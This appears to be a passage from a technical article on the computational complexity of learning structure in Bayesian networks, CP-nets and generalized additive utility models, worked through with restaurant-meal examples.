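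Ganian and Korchemna show a short way to turn any such puzzle into a search for a Bayesian network. For every arrow *x*→*y* in the puzzle, variable *y* gets one point for having *x* as a parent, and no other parent earns points. The total score of an acyclic graph is the number of puzzle arrows it keeps. For the five arrows above, the best score is 4. A fast method for finding the best-scoring network would therefore solve every feedback arc set puzzle quickly.

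This short argument assumes that the local scores can be any numbers. In the earlier proof, from *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* (Chickering, 1996), they had to come from applying a standard Bayesian score to data. The data set has a single record, in which every variable has the value 1, and the prior beliefs used in the score encode the puzzle. Each arrow of the puzzle becomes five extra variables. These variables reach their highest score only if the network's arrows around them point the right way, and any other arrangement loses at least 4% of that score. A network can score above a certain threshold only if few of these groups are arranged badly, which corresponds to removing few arrows from the puzzle.

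Chickering's result holds for any limit of two or more parents per variable. If each variable has at most one parent, an algorithm can find the best network in polynomial time. The diner's network has only one arrow, so it is an easy case, but if the wine depended on both the main course and the dessert, it would need two parents.

### Unlimited data do not always help

The search is hard even with unlimited data, not only with one record and an elaborate prior. With unlimited data, BIC and most other scores in use rank highest the graph with the fewest free parameters that can represent the true distribution exactly. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012; first published in 2003) proves that finding this graph is NP-hard even when the learner is given the distribution itself.

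The difficulty in this proof comes from variables that affect the data but aren't recorded. Suppose the price of fish affects the main course, the price of cake affects the dessert, and having a guest affects both. The receipts show the prices but not whether there was a guest. The main course and dessert are then related in the records, so the graph needs an arrow between them.

Suppose the arrow runs from main course to dessert. A diner who orders fish when it is expensive is more likely to have a guest, and so perhaps more likely to order cake. Among diners who ordered fish, the price of fish therefore helps to predict the dessert, even though it has no effect on that choice. The graph then needs another arrow from the price of fish to the dessert. If the first arrow runs from dessert to main course instead, the graph needs an arrow from the price of cake to the main course.

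A hidden variable can leave two ways to draw the arrows, and an arrow chosen in one place can complete a cycle with arrows chosen elsewhere. Chickering and colleagues' proof uses one hidden variable for each arrow of a feedback arc set problem.

The problem stays NP-hard even if an oracle instantly tells the learner which variables are independent given any others. It also stays NP-hard if each variable may have at most k parents, for any k of three or more. According to the journal version, by Chickering et al. (2004), it is still NP-hard when both conditions hold. For networks like these, the obstacle is computing time rather than a lack of data.

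### When the data fit a graph exactly

The picture is better if no hidden variables are at work. Suppose that some acyclic graph over the recorded variables accounts for every dependence and every independence in the distribution. *Greedy equivalence search* is then certain to find that graph, given enough data, up to differences that no data can reveal. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) describes its two phases:

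1. Start with no arrows. Make the addition that raises the score most, and repeat until no addition raises it.
2. Make the deletion that raises the score most, and repeat until no deletion raises it.

Simple uphill searches usually risk stopping at a graph that is better than its neighbours but not the best. With unlimited data and an exact fit, this two-phase search avoids that problem. In the first phase, some added arrow will raise the score as long as the graph cannot represent the distribution, so the phase ends with a graph that can. That graph may have surplus arrows, which the second phase removes.

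The guarantee covers the result of the search but not its running time. *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes that when the graph is very dense, the number of possible next steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Chickering (2015), in *Selective Greedy Equivalence Search*, skips some deletions and proves that the number of score evaluations is then polynomial in the number of variables. It can still grow exponentially with other measures of complexity, such as the largest number of parents. The method is therefore fast for sparse graphs, where each variable has few parents.

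With limited data, the scores may lead the search to the wrong graph even if an exact graph exists. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* cites work by Hauser and Bühlmann showing that a third phase, which reverses arrows, can help in such cases. Chickering and colleagues doubt that the exact-fit assumption holds in most real-world settings. One reason to doubt it for records of people's choices is that moods, company and advertising affect many choices at once but are rarely recorded.

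### Trees, and why they are easy

If each variable may have at most one parent, a method discovered by Chow and Liu finds the best network quickly, without any assumption about how well it fits. The resulting networks are called Chow-Liu trees. The method measures how strongly each pair of variables is related by their *mutual information*, the average improvement in log-likelihood per record from an arrow between them. For main course and wine, it is 5.1/100, or 0.051. The log-likelihood of a tree is the number of records times the total mutual information of its connected pairs, plus a constant that is the same for every tree.

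The direction of the arrows doesn't affect this sum, so preferences between variables can't form a cycle as they did for *a*, *b* and *c*. The task is to connect all the variables without loops so that the connections have the highest total, which is the *maximum spanning tree* problem. A simple greedy method solves it exactly. As *Score-Based Structure Learning* notes, the time needed grows with the square of the number of variables.

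A simpler kind of network is not always easier to find. The best tree is easy to find, even though twenty variables have about 2.6 × 10²³ possible trees. A *path* is a tree in which no variable has more than two neighbours, and twenty variables have only about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ of them. Yet finding the best path is NP-hard, according to a 2001 result by Meek that Chickering and colleagues cite. Once a variable in a path has two neighbours, it can't be connected to any others, so the choices restrict each other again.

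### Where the boundary lies in 2026

Many structures lie between trees and arbitrary acyclic graphs. One is the *polytree*, in which a variable can have several parents but the connections form no loop, even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. For example, wine could depend on both the main course and the dessert, as long as those two had no other connection. Making predictions from a polytree takes only polynomial time, but finding the best polytree is NP-hard even when each variable has at most two parents.

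Ganian and Korchemna show how much the difficulty depends on the local scores, as does *Exact and Approximate Algorithms for Polytree Learning* (Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge, 2026). A local score is *additive* if each parent contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other parents. In the four-variable example, the scores for *a* are additive, since *b* and *c* contribute 1 each and 2 together, but the scores for *b* are not, since *a* and *c* contribute 1 each and 3 together.

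| Networks allowed | Local scores | Finding the best network | What a fast method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytrees | Any | NP-hard; time 3ⁿ | Little better than a factor of n |
| Polytrees, at most k parents | Any | NP-hard for k ≥ 2; time (2 + ε)ⁿ | Within a factor of k + 1 |
| Polytrees, at most k parents | Additive | Polynomial for fixed k | The best network |
| Acyclic graphs, at most k parents | Any | NP-hard for k ≥ 2 | Within a factor of k |
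| Acyclic graphs | Additive | NP-hard | Within a factor of 2 |

Here n is the number of variables, ε is any positive number, and the running times omit polynomial factors. "Within a factor of 2" means the method's network gets at least half the best possible score, if the graph without arrows scores zero.

For twenty variables, 3ⁿ is about 3.5 billion and 2ⁿ about one million, so limiting the number of parents saves a lot of time. Harviainen and colleagues save this time by building the polytree in an order that leaves few variables half-finished at any moment. They also show that a substantially faster method, such as one that takes time 1.9ⁿ, would contradict the *set cover conjecture*, an unproved assumption about another well-studied problem.

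With additive scores, the best polytree is easy to find for much the same reason as the best Chow-Liu tree. If a node can have any number of parents, each possible connection has a fixed value, the larger of its scores in the two directions, and the best polytree is a maximum spanning tree. A fixed limit on the number of parents makes the problem harder, but it can still be solved in polynomial time. Ganian and Korchemna claimed in 2021 that the limited problem was NP-hard even with a limit of one parent, but they corrected the mistake in their 2026 version.

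Finding the best general acyclic graph is still hard when scores are additive, because the feedback arc set argument above uses only additive scores. But getting at least half of the best score is easy. A computer can put the variables in any order, find the best network for that order and for its reverse, and keep the one with the higher score. This works because either the forward arrows or the backward arrows of the best graph account for at least half of its score, and neither set contains a cycle.

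### When approximation is hard too

If the local scores are not additive, even a rough approximation can be infeasible to compute. Harviainen and colleagues show this with another classic problem. In their construction, lines join some pairs of variables, and each variable scores one point if its parents are exactly its neighbours, and zero otherwise. Two neighbours can't both score, because each would have to be the other's parent. The variables that score in the best network therefore form the largest possible set with no two neighbours, called a *maximum independent set*.

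Even approximating the largest set of this kind is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of, for example, n⁰·⁹⁹ of the optimum, either for this problem or for learning networks without a limit on parents. A factor of n is easy to guarantee, because the highest local score is at least 1/n of the best total. So a method that gives parents to only one variable is already close to the best general guarantee possible in polynomial time.

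Limiting the number of parents each variable can have makes it easier to get close to the best score. A greedy method repeatedly picks the highest-scoring parent set that the network's constraints allow. For polytrees with at most k parents per variable, Harviainen and colleagues prove that the greedy method's score is within a factor of k + 1 of the best. They give an example with up to five parents in which the greedy method stops at a score of 10 and the best polytree scores 54. A similar 2008 method by Ziegler comes within a factor of k for general acyclic graphs. If the unique games conjecture, also unproved, is true, no fast method can do much better for either kind of network.

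These guarantees cover only a network's score, so a network with half of the best possible score may still have many arrows in the wrong places.

### Ruling out connections in advance

An analyst may know that some variables cannot depend directly on each other. Ganian and Korchemna study the *superstructure*, an undirected graph that connects two variables if either could usefully be a parent of the other. The search is easier when this graph has fewer loops. If removing k connections would leave no loops, their method quickly reduces the problem to an equivalent one with at most 16k variables. For example, if the superstructure of a 1,000-variable problem is a tree plus three extra connections, the reduced problem has at most 48 variables. Exact search on the reduced problem may still take a long time, but that time no longer grows exponentially with the original number of variables.

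Requiring few loops in total is restrictive, but Ganian and Korchemna also find a method that works when there are many loops, as long as only a few pass near any one variable. Other kinds of simplicity don't help as much. The search can still be hard when a small group of variables is involved in every possible connection and each remaining variable connects to at most two variables in that group. In that case, the exponential growth in running time probably can't be confined to the size of the group.

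With additive scores, a superstructure with small *treewidth* is enough to make the search fast. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph in which all n variables are connected to each other has treewidth n − 1. For treewidth w, the search takes time proportional to 2^(cw²) · n, where c is a constant, so doubling the number of variables doubles the time if the treewidth stays the same.

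Real scores such as BIC are not additive, but some practical methods treat them as almost additive. Ganian and Korchemna describe algorithms by Scanagatta and colleagues that estimate the score of a parent set by adding the scores of two smaller sets and making a small correction. These algorithms can handle thousands of variables, but they may miss parents that matter only in combination, such as *a* and *c* for variable *b* above.

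### What practical methods achieve

In practice, heuristics often find useful networks, but their accuracy falls as the number of variables grows. *Scalable Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks by Learning Algorithm Ensembles* (Liu, Ou-yang and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary tests of 15 methods, only two of which reached an F1 score of around 0.5 on 1,000 variables in a reasonable time. The F1 score combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method finds. A score of 0.5 could mean that half of the reported arrows are wrong and half of the true ones are missing.

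One of the two methods was a fast version of greedy equivalence search. The other, PC-Stable, tests which variables are independent and doesn't score whole graphs. At 10,000 variables, none of the 15 methods produced a network, even after about 24 hours.

Problems of that size call for dividing the variables into clusters, learning a small network for each and joining the networks. Liu and colleagues found that no single algorithm was reliable on every cluster, so they trained an *ensemble*, which runs several algorithms with different settings and keeps the best result. On 10,000 variables, the ensemble was usually 30% to 225% more accurate than the same approach with one algorithm. It also worked on 30,000 variables without retraining. The approach suits networks whose clusters have few connections between them, although it remained competitive on some networks without such clusters. Their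 experiments used continuous variables with linear relationships, which are in some ways simpler to model than people's choices of dishes.

More recent methods, including NOTEARS and LEAST, turn the search into a continuous optimisation problem. Every possible arrow gets a numerical weight, and a smooth equation or penalty on the weights discourages cycles. A computer can then adjust all the weights gradually instead of adding and removing arrows one at a time. But the set of weights that produce no cycles is not convex. For example, averaging the weights of a graph with only the arrow a→b and a graph with only b→a gives a graph with both arrows, which form a cycle. So these methods can also stop at a solution that isn't the best.

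Other methods estimate how probable each graph is instead of choosing a single best one. *Generative Flow Networks* trains a neural network to build acyclic graphs piece by piece, so that it produces each graph about as often as the data and prior beliefs warrant. Computing these probabilities exactly is usually impossible because there are too many graphs, but the approximation shows which arrows appear in most of the plausible graphs. With 25 meals on record, for instance, the approximation could show that an arrow between main course and wine is plausible but uncertain, whereas the graph with the highest BIC would leave it out.

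## Why is it hard to learn the dependencies in a CP-net?

How hard it is to learn the dependencies in a CP-net depends on the comparisons the learner sees. If the comparisons are free of errors and each is a swap, meaning the two options differ in only one attribute, a simple method can work one attribute at a time to build an acyclic CP-net that fits them. Avoiding cycles, which makes Bayesian networks hard to learn, is not a problem here. The learner still has to search for each attribute's parents, which is slow if an attribute may have many. If the options differ in two attributes, finding a CP-net that fits can be NP-hard.

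Both results come from *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009). The learner receives a list of pairwise comparisons and must find an acyclic CP-net that *entails* all of them, meaning that for each comparison, a chain of improving swaps leads from the rejected option to the chosen one.

### Why two differences are harder than one

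Lang and Mengin proved that fitting a CP-net can be NP-hard even without dependencies, but their proof used options that differ in three attributes, one for each literal in a 3-SAT clause. Dimopoulos and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with options that differ in only two attributes, when attributes can depend on each other. Their version remains NP-hard even if a CP-net with at most two parents per attribute fits the choices.

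The extra difficulty comes from detours. A chain of swaps can change an attribute on which the two options agree, and later change it back. Suppose another diner prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish, red wine with meat, cake with red wine and fruit with white wine. This chain improves the meal at every step:

1. Meat, white wine, fruit
2. Meat, red wine, fruit
3. Meat, red wine, cake
4. Fish, red wine, cake
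5. Fish, white wine, cake

So the diner prefers the last meal to the first. Both meals have white wine, and with white wine this diner prefers fruit to cake. The chain relies on a preference for cake that applies only with red wine, which neither meal includes.

A learner who sees only the first and last meals can't tell which detour connects them. Suppose both meals also include the same starter and bread, and swaps have shown that the diner prefers fruit to cake with that wine, starter and bread, whether the main course is fish or meat. The chain must then change the wine, the starter or the bread before it can change fruit to cake. This three-way "or" has the same form as a 3-SAT condition, even though the meals differ in only two attributes. Dimopoulos and colleagues prove their result by translating 3-SAT problems into lists of comparisons.

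A method *PAC-learns* a class of models ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") if, after enough random examples, it very probably finds a model that predicts nearly all new ones. Alanazi and colleagues explain that Dimopoulos and colleagues' result implies that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can PAC-learn acyclic CP-nets from general comparisons, even with a fixed limit of two or more parents. Even checking whether a proposed CP-net entails a comparison is NP-hard in general, but takes linear time for a swap.

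### Placing attributes one at a time

Dimopoulos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this difficulty by looking for CP-nets that explain the comparisons without detours. For two-valued attributes, it works as follows:

1. Start with no attributes in the net.
2. Take an attribute that isn't in the net yet and try to write a table for it without parents. If no such table fits the comparisons, try each attribute already in the net as its only parent, then each pair, and so on up to the limit.
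3. If a table fits, add the attribute with those parents and leave it unchanged from then on.
4. Repeat until the net contains every attribute or none of the remaining ones can be added.

To test a set of parents for an attribute, the algorithm looks at every comparison where the two options differ on that attribute. The attribute's preference table must put the chosen option's value first in the row for the parents' values in the chosen option, the row for their values in the rejected option, or both. Each comparison therefore gives a condition with at most two alternatives.

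Deciding whether all such two-part conditions can be true at once is called *2-SAT* and, unlike 3-SAT, takes linear time. If one part of a condition is false, the other must be true, so a computer can follow the consequences of each assumption until it reaches a contradiction or nothing more follows.

Dimopoulos and colleagues call a comparison *transparently entailed* if it passes this test for every attribute in which the options differ. If some acyclic CP-net within the limit on parents transparently entails all the comparisons, the algorithm finds a net that does so, though possibly a different one.

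Passing the test guarantees that a chain of improving swaps exists. We can build the chain by going through the attributes that differ, in the order the algorithm added them. If an attribute passed because of the row for the rejected option, its swap goes at the start of the chain, before any of its parents change. If it passed because of the row for the chosen option, its swap goes at the end, after all of its parents have changed. Adding a swap this way never invalidates the swaps already in the chain, since no attribute depends on those added after it.

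Every swap that a CP-net entails is transparent, because the parents have the same values in both options and so the same row applies to both. The comparison above between the meals with cake and fruit is not transparent, because both meals have white wine and the row for white wine puts fruit first.

### A meal with four attributes

Suppose the meal now ends with coffee or tea, and the restaurant has five comparisons:

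| | Chosen meal | Rejected meal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fish, white, cake, coffee | Meat, white, cake, coffee |
| 2 | Fish, white, fruit, tea | Fish, red, fruit, tea |
| 3 | Meat, red, fruit, tea | Meat, white, fruit, tea |
| 4 | Meat, red, cake, coffee | Meat, red, fruit, tea |
| 5 | Meat, red, fruit, tea | Meat, red, fruit, coffee |

The algorithm first tries tables without parents. Only comparison 1 changes the main course, so "fish over meat" fits. Only comparison 4 changes the dessert, so "cake over fruit" fits. No such table fits the wine, because comparison 2 requires white over red and comparison 3 requires red over white. None fits the hot drink either, because comparison 4 requires coffee over tea and comparison 5 requires tea over coffee.

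The algorithm then tries one parent for each of the two remaining attributes. With the main course as its parent, wine gets the rows "white with fish" and "red with meat", which fit both comparisons. Dessert wouldn't work as wine's parent because comparisons 2 and 3 both involve fruit.

For the hot drink, the main course fails as a parent because comparisons 4 and 5 both involve meat. With dessert as the parent, the conditions are:

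- Comparison 4: coffee over tea with cake, or coffee over tea with fruit.
- Comparison 5: tea over coffee with fruit.

Comparison 5 makes the second part of the first condition false, so the first part must be true. The finished table is "coffee with cake, tea with fruit". The restaurant never saw the diner choose between coffee and tea when the dessert was cake, but the 2-SAT test determines that row from a comparison in which the dessert also changed.

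The answer also depends on which comparisons the restaurant recorded. If comparison 5 had involved fish instead of meat, a table with coffee for meat and tea for fish would have fitted just as well. The algorithm would then have kept whichever parent it tried first, and the wrong choice would have led to wrong predictions about other meals.

### Why cycles cause no trouble

The algorithm never revisits an attribute after adding it, yet it can't get stuck if a suitable net exists. The attributes of any net that transparently entails the comparisons can be listed with parents before children. At each step, the first attribute on this list that the algorithm hasn't added has all its parents in the algorithm's net already, so at least one set of parents for it will pass the test. Adding other attributes early does no harm, because it only gives later attributes more possible parents.

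This shortcut doesn't work for Bayesian networks, because the search has to trade off a lower score for one variable against higher scores for others. Learning a CP-net from error-free comparisons involves no such trade-off, because each table either fits the comparisons or doesn't.

The shortcut fails when the records contain errors. Suppose no acyclic CP-net fits every swap, and the restaurant wants the one that contradicts the fewest. Call one value of each attribute its usual value, and suppose the records contain two kinds of swap:

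- For each attribute, there are many swaps in which all the other attributes have their usual values and the diner picks the usual value.
- For some pairs of attributes *x* and *y*, there is a single swap in which only *x* has an unusual value and the diner picks the unusual value of *y*.

A net with an arrow from *x* to *y* can match the single swap for that pair. Without the arrow, that swap falls in the same row as the many usual ones, which outnumber it, so the net contradicts it. Each missing arrow therefore adds exactly one contradicted swap. If the arrows form cycles, the restaurant has to leave out as few as possible to break them, which is the feedback arc set problem again. So finding the best acyclic CP-net for imperfect swaps is NP-hard, for the same reason as finding the best Bayesian network.

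### The search for parents

Even with error-free swaps, the algorithm may have to try many sets of parents. The number of sets per attribute grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of attributes and k is the largest number of parents allowed. With 100 attributes, there are up to 4,951 sets to try for each attribute if k is two, and up to about 75 million if k is five. The running time is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k.

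This search is a well-known problem in learning theory. A *k-junta* is a function of n two-valued inputs whose output depends on only k of them. The diner's preferred wine is a k-junta of the other attributes, and the k attributes that matter are the parents of wine, so learning the table for wine from random swaps is the same as learning a junta.

One reason juntas can be hard to learn is that several inputs may matter only in combination. Suppose a diner prefers white wine with fish and cake or with meat and fruit, and red wine with the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, the diner prefers white wine half the time with each main course and half the time with each dessert. Knowing only the main course or only the dessert doesn't help predict the preferred wine, even though the two together determine it, so a method that looks for parents one at a time would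 find none.

According to *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), the fastest known method for uniformly random examples, by Gregory Valiant, takes about n⁰·⁶ᵏ steps. Ignoring constants, for n = 100 inputs of which k = 5 matter, that is a million steps, compared with ten billion for nᵏ. There is strong evidence that the exponent must grow in proportion to k.

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) assumes that no algorithm can solve *learning with errors*, a lattice problem used in cryptography, in subexponential time. Under this assumption, it proves that no polynomial-time method can learn juntas if the number of inputs that matter grows even slightly faster than log log n × log log log n. This function grows extremely slowly, so there is probably no fast method that works for any number of parents.

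Learning is much faster when the learner can choose the examples. The time is then polynomial in n and 2ᵏ, so k no longer appears in the exponent of n (*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, 2025).

### How many swaps are needed?

Alanazi and colleagues use the *VC dimension* of a class of CP-nets to measure how much data is needed to learn them. When attributes have two values, this is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every possible combination of answers fits some CP-net in the class. The number of random swaps needed for accurate prediction grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

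| Acyclic CP-nets allowed | VC dimension for n attributes | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No dependencies | n | 10 |
| At most k parents | At least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1 | At least 35 for k = 2 |
| Any number of parents | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |

If the number of parents is unlimited, each new attribute roughly doubles the data needed. For three attributes, the VC dimension is 7. It can't be higher because any eight of the twelve swaps include at least one closed loop among the eight meals, and no acyclic CP-net allows a combination of answers that makes each meal in the loop better than the one before it.

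If each attribute has at most two parents, the VC dimension is at least 35, the number of table rows in the largest possible net. Counting the possible nets gives an upper bound. Each of the ten attributes has 46 possible sets of parents, and the tables have at most 35 two-way choices to fill in, so there are at most 46¹⁰ × 2³⁵ nets, or about 2⁹⁰. The VC dimension therefore can't exceed 90.

By the same count, choosing the parents takes up to 55 bits of information and filling in the tables takes up to 35, so finding the structure may need more data than fitting the local preferences, but not vastly more. By a standard calculation, about 660 random error-free swaps, out of 5,120 possible swaps, are enough to learn from. With that many, we can be 95% sure that any net that has at most two parents per variable and fits them all will correctly predict at least 90% of new swaps from the same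 source.

Proving that the structure is right takes more evidence than predicting well. Alanazi and colleagues work out the smallest set of well-chosen swaps that rules out every other acyclic CP-net. One of their three-attribute examples has the same structure as the first diner's preferences, with one arrow (main course to wine) and a third attribute that depends on nothing. It takes ten of the twelve possible swaps to single out this net, although four are enough to fill in its tables once the structure is known:

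- Dessert needs four swaps, because the diner might make an exception for any combination of main course and wine.
- Wine also needs four, because either of its rows might change with the dessert.
- Main course needs only two, one with each dessert. The swaps on wine have already shown that wine depends on the main course, so the main course can't depend on wine without forming a cycle.

Three-attribute nets with as many arrows as possible are the easiest to identify, requiring seven swaps. The swaps that fill in their seven rows also prove that every arrow belongs there, and any additional arrow would create a cycle. For the first diner, most of the evidence is needed to show that attributes do not interact.

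### Using a CP-net once it is learned

Some questions are easy to answer with a finished CP-net. To find the best meal, you start with the attributes that have no parents, choose the best value for each, and then do the same for the attributes that depend on them. Predicting a swap only requires reading one row. Checking whether the net ranks one arbitrary meal above another (a *dominance query*) is harder, because you have to find out whether any chain of improving swaps leads from the second meal to the first.

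The difficulty of dominance queries depends on the shape of the graph. The results below are for two-valued attributes:

| Graph | Difficulty of dominance queries |
|---|---|
| Tree | Time grows at most with the square of the number of attributes |
| Polytree with a limited number of parents | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete, even with at most three parents |
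| Any acyclic graph | NP-hard, and possibly harder than NP |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Boutilier and colleagues proved the results for trees and polytrees but left open how hard the problem is for acyclic graphs in general. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2022) report in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* that this question is still open. They describe a conjecture by Allen that whenever an acyclic CP-net ranks one option above another, some chain between them has length at most a constant times n². If the conjecture is true, the problem is in NP, because a computer could quickly check a given chain of that length.

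*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in NP, and most computer scientists believe they are harder. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, prove that dominance queries are among the hardest problems in PSPACE if the graph may contain cycles. Their proof relies on a connection with automated planning, where a program looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A complete option corresponds to a state and an improving swap to an action, so finding a chain of improving swaps is like finding a plan.

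In an acyclic CP-net, it is always easy to rule out at least one direction of preference between two different meals. At least one of the attributes on which they differ has no direct or indirect parents that also differ. The meal with the worse value for that attribute can't rank above the other, because the attribute's parents would have to change and then return to their original values, and improving swaps in an acyclic net never lead back to where they started. This doesn't show that the other meal is preferred, since the net may not rank the two at all. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes an algorithm for acyclic nets that can answer some dominance queries with a single check and breaks the others into smaller ones.

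A utility function avoids this problem, because comparing two meals only requires adding up their table entries. A CP-net can be easier to learn from swaps than to use afterwards. One compromise is to predict a preference only if the net transparently entails it, which takes a quick check of each attribute that differs. This would give no prediction for the two white-wine meals above, even though the diner's CP-net ranks one over the other. Michael and Papageorgiou (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, proposed an efficient way to check for transparency and ran the first experiments with Dimopoulos and colleagues' algorithm.

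## How are interactions found in utility functions and Markov random fields?

Finding the structure of a GAI utility means finding which small groups of attributes interact. Unlike the arrows in a Bayesian network, these groups don't have to avoid cycles, so one optimisation can consider every candidate group. The difficulty is that the number of candidates rises steeply with the size of the groups. If attributes interact only in pairs, there are few candidates, and fast methods provably find the right ones. For larger groups, there is good evidence that no method can avoid most of the extra work.

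### Why the two problems are the same

As the first section showed, a GAI utility combined with logit choice from the full menu is a Markov random field with the same groups. A method that recovers the groups of a field from samples therefore also recovers the groups of a utility from choices.

The match is exact only if every combination of options is available. Few restaurants offer every combination, but an online car configurator comes close because the buyer sets each option separately. The theorems below also assume that the records are independent choices made with the same utility.

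### When attributes belong in the same group

Fishburn gave an exact test for whether a set of groups is right, using gambles. Take the groups {main, wine} and {dessert} and these two gambles:

- Equal chances of fish, white wine and cake, or meat, red wine and fruit.
- Equal chances of fish, white wine and fruit, or meat, red wine and cake.

Both gambles give even chances of fish with white wine and meat with red, and both give even chances of cake and fruit. They differ only in which dessert comes with which main course. With the diner's utilities from the first section, each has an expected utility of 2.25. Fishburn's condition is that the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for each group of attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier explain that a GAI utility with those groups exists exactly when this condition holds.

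Main course and wine fail the test if they are put in separate groups, as health and wealth would in the first section's example. With fruit for dessert, an even gamble between fish with white wine and meat with red has an expected utility of 2, but an even gamble between fish with red and meat with white has an expected utility of 1.

### Why the tables are not unique

When groups overlap, utility can move from one table to another through the shared attribute, as the wine example in the first section showed. Fishburn's *canonical decomposition* fixes the tables by choosing a default outcome. Suppose the dessert should also suit the wine, so that the groups are {main, wine} and {wine, dessert}. With fish and fruit as defaults, the decomposition is

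u(main, wine, dessert) = u(main, wine, fruit) + [u(fish, wine, dessert) − u(fish, wine, fruit)]

The first term is the table for main course and wine, and the bracket is the table for wine and dessert. Each entry now has a definite meaning, since it comes from the utilities of complete meals.

But the tables depend on the default. Suppose the diner gets an extra 0.5 from white wine with fruit or red wine with cake. In the first table, white wine is then 1.5 above red for fish if the default is fruit, but only 0.5 above if it is cake.

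The tables can also depend on the order in which the analyst lists the groups. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give this example, in which higher values of each attribute are never worse:

U = x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂)

One canonical decomposition includes the term −min(x₁, x₂) when the default for every attribute is zero. That term never rises, and often falls, when either attribute improves. An analyst looking only at this term might conclude that the person dislikes both attributes. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that if attributes take finitely many values and interact only in pairs, the analyst can always choose tables that never fall when an attribute improves.

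Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, use a decomposition that needs no default, called the *ANOVA decomposition*. Every table must average zero over each of its attributes, and this makes the tables unique. Let m be +1 for fish and −1 for meat, w be +1 for white wine and −1 for red, and d be +1 for cake and −1 for fruit. The original diner's utility is then

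u(meal) = 1.75 + m + 0.5mw + 0.25d

Wine has no term of its own because the diner likes the two wines equally when averaged over both main courses. It affects utility only through the product mw. Herin and colleagues explain that the tables can be rearranged in many ways, but the largest groups stay the same. A known utility function therefore determines which attributes interact.

### A ranking may not settle the groups

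If the person never makes an error, comparisons reveal only a ranking, and one ranking can fit different groups of attributes. For example, a diner might always prefer fish to meat, white wine to red and cake to fruit, and care most about the main course. This diner would give up white wine to get cake when the main course is fish, but would give up cake to get white wine when it is meat.

| Extra utility of | Groups {main, wine}, {dessert} | Groups {main, dessert}, {wine} |
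|---|---|---|
| White wine, with fish | 1 | 2 |
| White wine, with meat | 3 | 2 |
| Cake, with fish | 2 | 3 |
| Cake, with meat | 2 | 1 |

Suppose fish adds 10 to the utility of a meal with red wine and fruit. One utility function has wine matter less with fish, and the other has dessert matter more with fish, but both rank the eight meals in the same order. No additive utility gives this ranking, so one of the two interactions must be present, but no number of error-free comparisons can show which. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, also note that a ranking may have no single finest decomposition.

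If the diner occasionally made errors, their frequency would show which utility is correct. Under the logit choice model, the first utility implies that the diner picks white over red 73% of the time with fish and 95% of the time with meat, while the second implies 88% with both.

### Fitting every group at once

A car configurator with 30 two-valued options has 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 142,506 groups of five. Any of these groups might have a table in the buyer's utility function.

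Bigot and colleagues set a limit k on group size and include a table for every group up to that size, so they don't have to search through sets of groups one by one. Each error-free comparison becomes a linear inequality in the table entries, so a linear programme can find a utility that fits, just as it can when the groups are known. For 30 options, the programme has at most 1,800 unknowns when k is two, 34,280 when it is three and about five million when it is five. For any fixed k, the computing time and the number of comparisons needed for accurate prediction are polynomial in the number of attributes.

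For small groups, then, an analyst can predict choices without first finding the structure. The catch is that the fitted utility may use many groups that it doesn't need. Bigot and colleagues suggest two ways to simplify it:

- Minimise the sum of the table entries, with none below zero. This is still a linear programme, and it produces tables that can't be split into smaller ones.
- Minimise the number of nonzero entries. This requires a *mixed-integer programme*, in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1, and such programmes are NP-hard in general.

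The two aims can conflict. In one of Bigot and colleagues' two-attribute examples, the utility with the smaller sum has four nonzero entries, while another that fits equally well has three. They suggest starting with k = 1 and raising the limit only if the model doesn't fit. If the buyer sometimes makes errors, each inequality can include some slack, and the programme then minimises the total slack.

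### When smaller groups give no clue

Raising the limit step by step, or adding one attribute at a time, works well if large groups leave traces in smaller ones. They don't always. In the previous section, one diner's choice of wine depended on the main course and dessert only in combination, and a utility can have the same pattern. Suppose the buyer's utility depends on only three of the 30 options, each coded as +1 if the car has it and −1 if not:

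u = x₁ × x₂ × x₃

This buyer likes cars with one or all three of the options and dislikes cars with none or two.

| x₁ | x₂ | Utility if x₃ = +1 | Utility if x₃ = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The average is zero in every row, so knowing x₁ and x₂ doesn't help predict the utility. Neither does knowing any other pair or any single option. In the buyer's purchases, each of the three options appears half the time, and each pair takes its four combinations equally often. Even with unlimited data, a greedy search that adds the most informative option or pair has no basis for choosing one. This utility is called a *parity* function because its value depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd.

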